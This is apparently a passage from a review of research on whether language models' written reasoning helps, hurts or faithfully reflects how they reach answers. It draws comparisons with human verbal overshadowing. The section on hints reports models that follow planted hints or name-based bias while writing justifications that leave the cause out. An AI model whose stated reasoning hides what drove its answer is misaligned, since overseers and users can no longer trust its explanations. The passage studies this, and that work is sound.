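| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

The model trained on swapped solutions got 82% of familiar problems right, although its written reasoning was always about something else. The model with no reasoning did better, at 88%. Short problems raised both averages, so the 82% doesn't prove that written reasoning has no effect on answers. The swapped model solved nearly all problems of up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. On problems longer than those it had trained on, it did little better than the roughly 15% it would have got by always answering zero.

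These results show only how well a small model can do if it learns to work without useful reasoning. The swapped reasoning never helped with the problem during training, so training favoured ignoring it and working directly from the problem. But a model trained on valid solutions may have come to depend on them. To find out, an experimenter would have to give that model another problem's reasoning when testing it. In the same way, if people practised sums for months while saying "ba", their success wouldn't show how anyone else does sums.

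The scrambled solutions show that text can help without making sense to a reader. When the first 30% of sentences were scrambled, no solution passed the check, but the model got 75% of the 15-operation problems right, compared with 25% for the model with no reasoning. The scrambled part still contained the names and numbers, and the intact sentences that followed often restated the values they used, as in "3 + w = 3 + 18 = 21".

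Even the model trained on valid solutions didn't always write valid ones. At 23 operations, 31.6% of its right answers came with reasoning that failed the check, compared with 0.5% at 15. Some of these failures may be harmless, because the check rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if that quantity has the right value.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Experimenters usually test whether reasoning is faithful by planting a suggestion in the question, rather than changing the reasoning, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern.

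In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test with reasoning models and several kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Later that year, the evaluation organisation METR pointed out that most such hints are very easy to use. For example, a model can follow a recommendation to pick option B without any written reasoning. METR therefore used hints that the models had to work through before using them, and the models then almost always mentioned them in their reasoning.

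Hints also seem to have less effect when the model needs its reasoning. Fu and colleagues added a sentence to the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong number, but left the model's original steps in place. On addition, random steps had done no harm, but the hint lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 99.8% to 82.6%. Its accuracy didn't fall with the hint on multiplication, where random steps had greatly reduced accuracy.

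A 2026 experiment with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters found a similar contrast. Misleading suggestions changed at most 2.2% of answers on GSM8K, but between 4% and 41% on multiple-choice questions about facts and common sense. The need to reason may not fully explain this difference, because a model can check a suggested number by doing the calculation but can't check a suggested letter that way. A model is also much more likely to choose a particular wrong letter by chance than a particular wrong number. Because suggestions changed only 13 GSM8K answers in total, the experiment can't show whether models mention hints more often when they need to reason.

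Reasoning that leaves out a hint that changed the answer is unfaithful, but it may still have helped produce the answer. The hint can affect which facts the model recalls and whether it checks them, and the resulting text can then lead the model to the hinted option.

Macar and colleagues added a hint to factual questions, saying that a professor favoured a wrong option. They chose 40 pieces of reasoning by a 14-billion-parameter model that ended in the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. They removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first few sentences of the reasoning, and let it continue 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model chose the professor's answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer even without the hint.

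It is less certain that the hint put the bias in the reasoning. Any reasoning that ends in a wrong answer will probably lead a model towards that answer as the model reads more of it. Transplanting reasoning that reached the same wrong answers without a hint would show how much of the rise comes from the hint. The model also wrote "wait" 30% less often when it had a hint, which is some separate evidence that hints change the writing.

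The same researchers had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants whose CVs were identical apart from the name. Models almost never mention an applicant's ethnicity or gender as a reason. But sentences that called an applicant overqualified made an interview less likely, and the name affected how often the model wrote some of the sentences that influenced its decisions. A reader would have to compare many decisions about the same CV to see the name's influence, because a single decision contains only ordinary remarks about experience.

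## Tasks on which putting thoughts into words makes performance worse

Sometimes a model answers a question correctly at once but incorrectly after writing out its reasoning. Ballon and colleagues found such reversals on GPQA Diamond. The model didn't need the reasoning to get the question right, but it probably used it, because otherwise its answer should have stayed the same. A single reversal is weak evidence, since a model may switch between two answers whatever it writes. But such switching alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so if accuracy falls across a whole set of questions, writing the reasoning must have had some effect.

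Psychologists knew of tasks on which words harm people's performance long before anyone tested language models on them.

### Describing a face

In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some participants then wrote a description of the robber, while others did unrelated writing, such as listing American states and their capitals. Those who had described the robber later picked him out of a photo line-up about 25 percentage points less often, an effect called verbal overshadowing. Both groups had been writing, so the harm must have come from describing the face, not from using words in general.

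Later experiments usually found smaller effects, and some found none. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, therefore had many laboratories repeat the experiment with the original video and line-up. In the first protocol, participants watched the 44-second video, wrote for five minutes and then spent 20 minutes on a crossword. This order was a mistake, and matched a different experiment from the 1990 paper. Most of the laboratories then also ran the intended order, with the crossword before the writing.

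| Order after the video | Effect in 1990, in percentage points | Effect in the replication (95% interval) | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, other task, line-up | −22 | −4.0 (−7.2 to −0.9) | 31 |
| Other task, description, line-up | −25 | −16.3 (−20.5 to −12.1) | 22 |

The effect is real, but it depends heavily on timing. With the first order, every laboratory's own interval included zero, so anyone who only counted significant results would have concluded that there was no effect. Changing the order altered the delays both before and after the description, so the experiments can't show which delay matters.

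It is also unclear whether describing the robber damaged people's memory of him. Among participants who failed to pick him, those who had written a description were more likely to say he wasn't there than to choose someone else, compared with those who hadn't. Writing the description may have made them more cautious, which could only lower their scores because the robber was always in the line-up. A line-up without him would help to separate the two explanations, because cautious people should do better on it.

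Faces are not the only case. *Why do words hurt* lists similar findings for colours, music, voices and abstract figures.

### Learning pictures without naming them

If putting thoughts into words makes performance worse on a task, preventing people from doing it should improve their performance. Brandimonte, Hitch and Bishop tested this with easily named pictures in *Influence of short-term memory codes on visual image processing* (1992). People learned the pictures, then recalled each one and mentally removed part of it to discover another object in what was left. They did this better if they had been under articulatory suppression while learning the pictures.

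Suppression made no difference when people worked on a picture they had just seen, or when the pictures were hard to name. In a related task, people had to rotate a remembered shape by 90 degrees to find two hidden letters. This was again harder when they had named the shapes while learning them.

According to *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, suppression helps because it prevents people from forming a verbal memory that competes with the visual one. The visual memory probably survives, since suitable cues, even names people had made up themselves, could improve performance in later experiments.

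The main weakness of most suppression experiments is that suppression may make people worse at a task by distracting them. These results avoid that weakness, because distraction is unlikely to make people better at transforming a picture, or to do so only when the picture is easy to name. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people silently name pictures without being asked to, and that the names affect what they can do later. They don't show that people use words during the transformation, because the suppression took place while people were learning the pictures.

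### Why thinking aloud usually does little harm

The meta-analysis mentioned earlier, by Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011), found that thinking aloud had no effect on performance on average. Some harm might have been expected, given how much putting thoughts into words can hurt performance.

Ericsson (2002) attributes the difference to the procedures. In a think-aloud study, people freely voice the thoughts they are having. In the robbery experiment, participants had to spend five minutes describing a face, which they might never have done otherwise. This account is plausible and fits the finding that asking people for explanations changes their performance.

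Thinking aloud can affect performance on particular tasks even if its average effect is zero. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) tested four tasks and found that thinking aloud changed accuracy on two, simple addition and a choice between gambles. It also generally slowed people down. In *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, Fox and Charness (2010) found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on a test of visual patterns. *Tell Us What You Really Think* found that thinking aloud did not disrupt performance on trick questions that prompt a quick wrong answer.

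Telling a model to think step by step may be closer to asking a person for a description than to asking them to think aloud. If the model would otherwise answer at once, the instruction makes it produce new words instead of voicing ones it was already producing. This distinction applies less to a reasoning model, which writes at length by default.

### Six tasks from the psychology laboratory

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used findings about people to predict where written reasoning would harm models' performance. They chose six tasks on which verbal thinking makes people perform worse. They expected written reasoning to make models worse too only on tasks where people and models have the same limitations, which they thought was true of three of the six.

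In the first of those three, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then decided whether a new string followed the same rules. Each string that broke the rules differed from a correct one by a single letter. People can often sort such strings without being able to state the rules, and in some experiments, trying to put the rules into words made them worse at it.

In the face task, a model saw one face and had to choose which of five others was the same person. All the faces in a problem matched on seven describable features, including age group, eye colour and hair, so listing those features was no help.

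In the third task, the model had to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to. One feature predicted the group 80% of the time, but each vehicle also had a unique colour, so a model could avoid all mistakes by remembering the group for each colour. The model went through the list, with feedback after each guess, until it got all ten right in one pass or had completed 15 passes.

| Model | Letter strings: at once | With reasoning | Faces: at once | With reasoning | Passes to learn vehicles: at once | With reasoning |
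|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 29.6% | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 97.8% | 94.8% | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 54.6% | not tested | not tested |

Most of these losses are large. Nearly all the other models that Liu and colleagues tested on the strings and faces also did significantly worse with reasoning. The exception was one open-weight model that scored below chance on the faces with or without reasoning.

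The paper's best-known figure, a loss of 36.3 points, is less useful. It compares OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons, with GPT-4o answering at once, so the difference between the models may account for some of it. GPT-4o's own loss on the full set was 23.1 points. (The 36.3 points also come from a subset of 440 problems on which GPT-4o scored 94.0%. If Liu and colleagues had drawn those problems one by one at random, a score so far above its usual 87.5% would be very unlikely.)

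The vehicle task most clearly indicates what went wrong. When GPT-4o answered without reasoning first, it consistently labelled every vehicle correctly by the second or third pass. With reasoning, its score levelled off at about eight out of ten, the same as following the 80% rule alone would give. The right answers were already in its input, but the reasoning seems to have led it back to the rule. People who had to explain their classifications also favoured general rules and learned more slowly, although they gave their explanations after the feedback, while the models wrote theirs before each guess.

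### Where the human pattern did not carry over

The other three tasks gave mixed results. In one, people who first explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. Reasoning made GPT-4o much better at this task, raising its accuracy on one set of statements from 53.2% to 93.9%. Liu and colleagues point out that reasoning can't lower a model's accuracy much if the model does no better than chance without it. On their 2025 conference poster, they instead emphasise that models have logical expertise the human participants lacked.

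Both explanations may be right, but they would have been hard to predict from the human experiment alone. A researcher would also have needed to know how well models did without reasoning.

In another task, people judge more accurately how far a glass can tilt before it spills if they imagine tilting it than if they reason in words. Written reasoning made no significant difference to the models' performance. Liu and colleagues think this is because models have no experience of movement, so reasoning in words doesn't replace a better method. But the experiment used only 100 problems. If we treat the two conditions as independent samples, the difference had to be about 19 points or more for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment could easily have missed a loss as large as GPT-4o's 12.8 points on the face task.

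The last task was to choose the best of four apartments from a long list of statements about their features. People who had seen each statement only briefly chose better after a distracting task than after deliberating. The models had access to every statement while answering, and reasoning mostly helped. When the best apartment was well ahead of the others, reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95%. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 43% to 20%, but because it often failed to give an answer after reasoning.

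The 2024 version of the paper reports no harm from reasoning on these three tasks, which contradicts its own results. For example, Claude 3 Opus's score on one set of contradictions fell from 66.2% to 58.7% with reasoning, too large a drop to be chance with 1,350 problems. The final 2025 version corrects this by describing the effects as positive, neutral and negative.

Liu and colleagues also compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of answers with and without reasoning, and found significantly more and larger losses in their own. Choosing tasks from psychology therefore seems to be a good way to find cases where reasoning makes performance worse. But the 50 results are far from 50 independent tests of this method, because they come from only six tasks and repeatedly use the same models.

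### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More recent experiments have looked at how much a model reasons, as well as whether it does. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked reasoning models questions such as how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has. The answer was always two, but the prompt also contained up to five irrelevant pieces of mathematics or code.

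They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. First, they asked for more or less reasoning, using a token budget and words such as "think harder". Second, they sampled five answers to each question without mentioning length, and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

With the mathematical distractions, Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with longer reasoning in both setups. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but only in the comparison of shorter and longer answers. OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

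The fall for DeepSeek-R1 is the largest, but it is weaker evidence about cause, because models also write more when a question is hard for them. Asking for more reasoning avoids this problem, although "think harder" may suggest that the question has a hidden difficulty. For Opus 4, the two setups have different weaknesses but gave similar results, which makes it more likely that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

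The written reasoning supports this. Models typically started on the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the details. They also tried to use everything in the prompt, which is often useful. Gema and colleagues found no such fall on ordinary arithmetic problems, including GSM8K. On logic puzzles, several models improved when the researchers asked for more reasoning, but longer answers to the same puzzle were generally less accurate than shorter ones. An experimenter who had compared only longer and shorter answers could easily have blamed the reasoning for errors caused by the puzzles' difficulty.

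*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with length and then falls. One proposed reason is that errors accumulate. Suppose that a model solves a problem in *n* steps, makes an error in each with probability *e*, and never corrects one. Its chance of success is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

Splitting a problem into more steps helps at first, because each step gets easier, but with too many steps the overall chance of an error rises again. In an invented example, a model that takes five large steps with a 4% error rate on each has an 82% chance of success. Ten smaller steps with a 1% error rate raise that to 90%, but 40 steps with a 0.5% error rate bring it back to 82%. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes instead that the model's capacity for attention sets the limit, so that a long text causes errors even if each step is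 easy.

Neither explanation covers every case. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker meant, where a literal first reading was often wrong. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the first answer was sometimes right and further reasoning led the model to abandon it. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was correlated with more failures on questions about other people's beliefs. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem, which suggests that the reasoning itself caused some of the failures.

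Training also affects whether reasoning hurts performance. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound, whose accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as right answers, reasoning improved its accuracy, which peaked at 77.1% with 35–40 tokens of reasoning, about two sentences. The harm came at least partly from how the model had learned to reason, rather than from an unavoidable conflict between words and sounds.

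### The same outcome or the same cause

Liu and colleagues used the human findings to identify real failures in models, but similar failures can have different causes. In the face task, for example, a human witness has to remember the robber's face, so describing it can interfere with the memory. The models didn't have to remember the first face, because it stayed in their input throughout. The closest human experiment would have people describe a face while looking at all the photographs. Liu and colleagues attribute the harm in both cases to the coarseness of language, which is possible, but it can't be the whole explanation for people if the timing of the description matters so much.

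The evidence for a shared cause is stronger on the vehicle task, because GPT-4o's score levelled off at the level expected if it were relying on the general rule. Even there, people and models may favour general rules for different reasons. The fruit questions have no obvious human counterpart, and a researcher who looked only for tasks on which people overthink would probably have missed them.

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) gave people and models the same word analogies and found that misleading similarities in meaning made both perform worse. They still consider it unclear whether thinking step by step helps people and models for similar reasons.

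Researchers could test for a shared cause by changing the task feature thought to cause the harm. If language is too coarse for faces, reasoning should stop hurting models when one candidate has a scar or an unusual nose that is easy to describe. In people, verbal overshadowing doesn't extend to material that is easy to put into words, such as a spoken statement. Liu and colleagues' comparisons also lack a filler-text condition, which would show how much of the loss comes from what the model writes and how much from delaying the answer.
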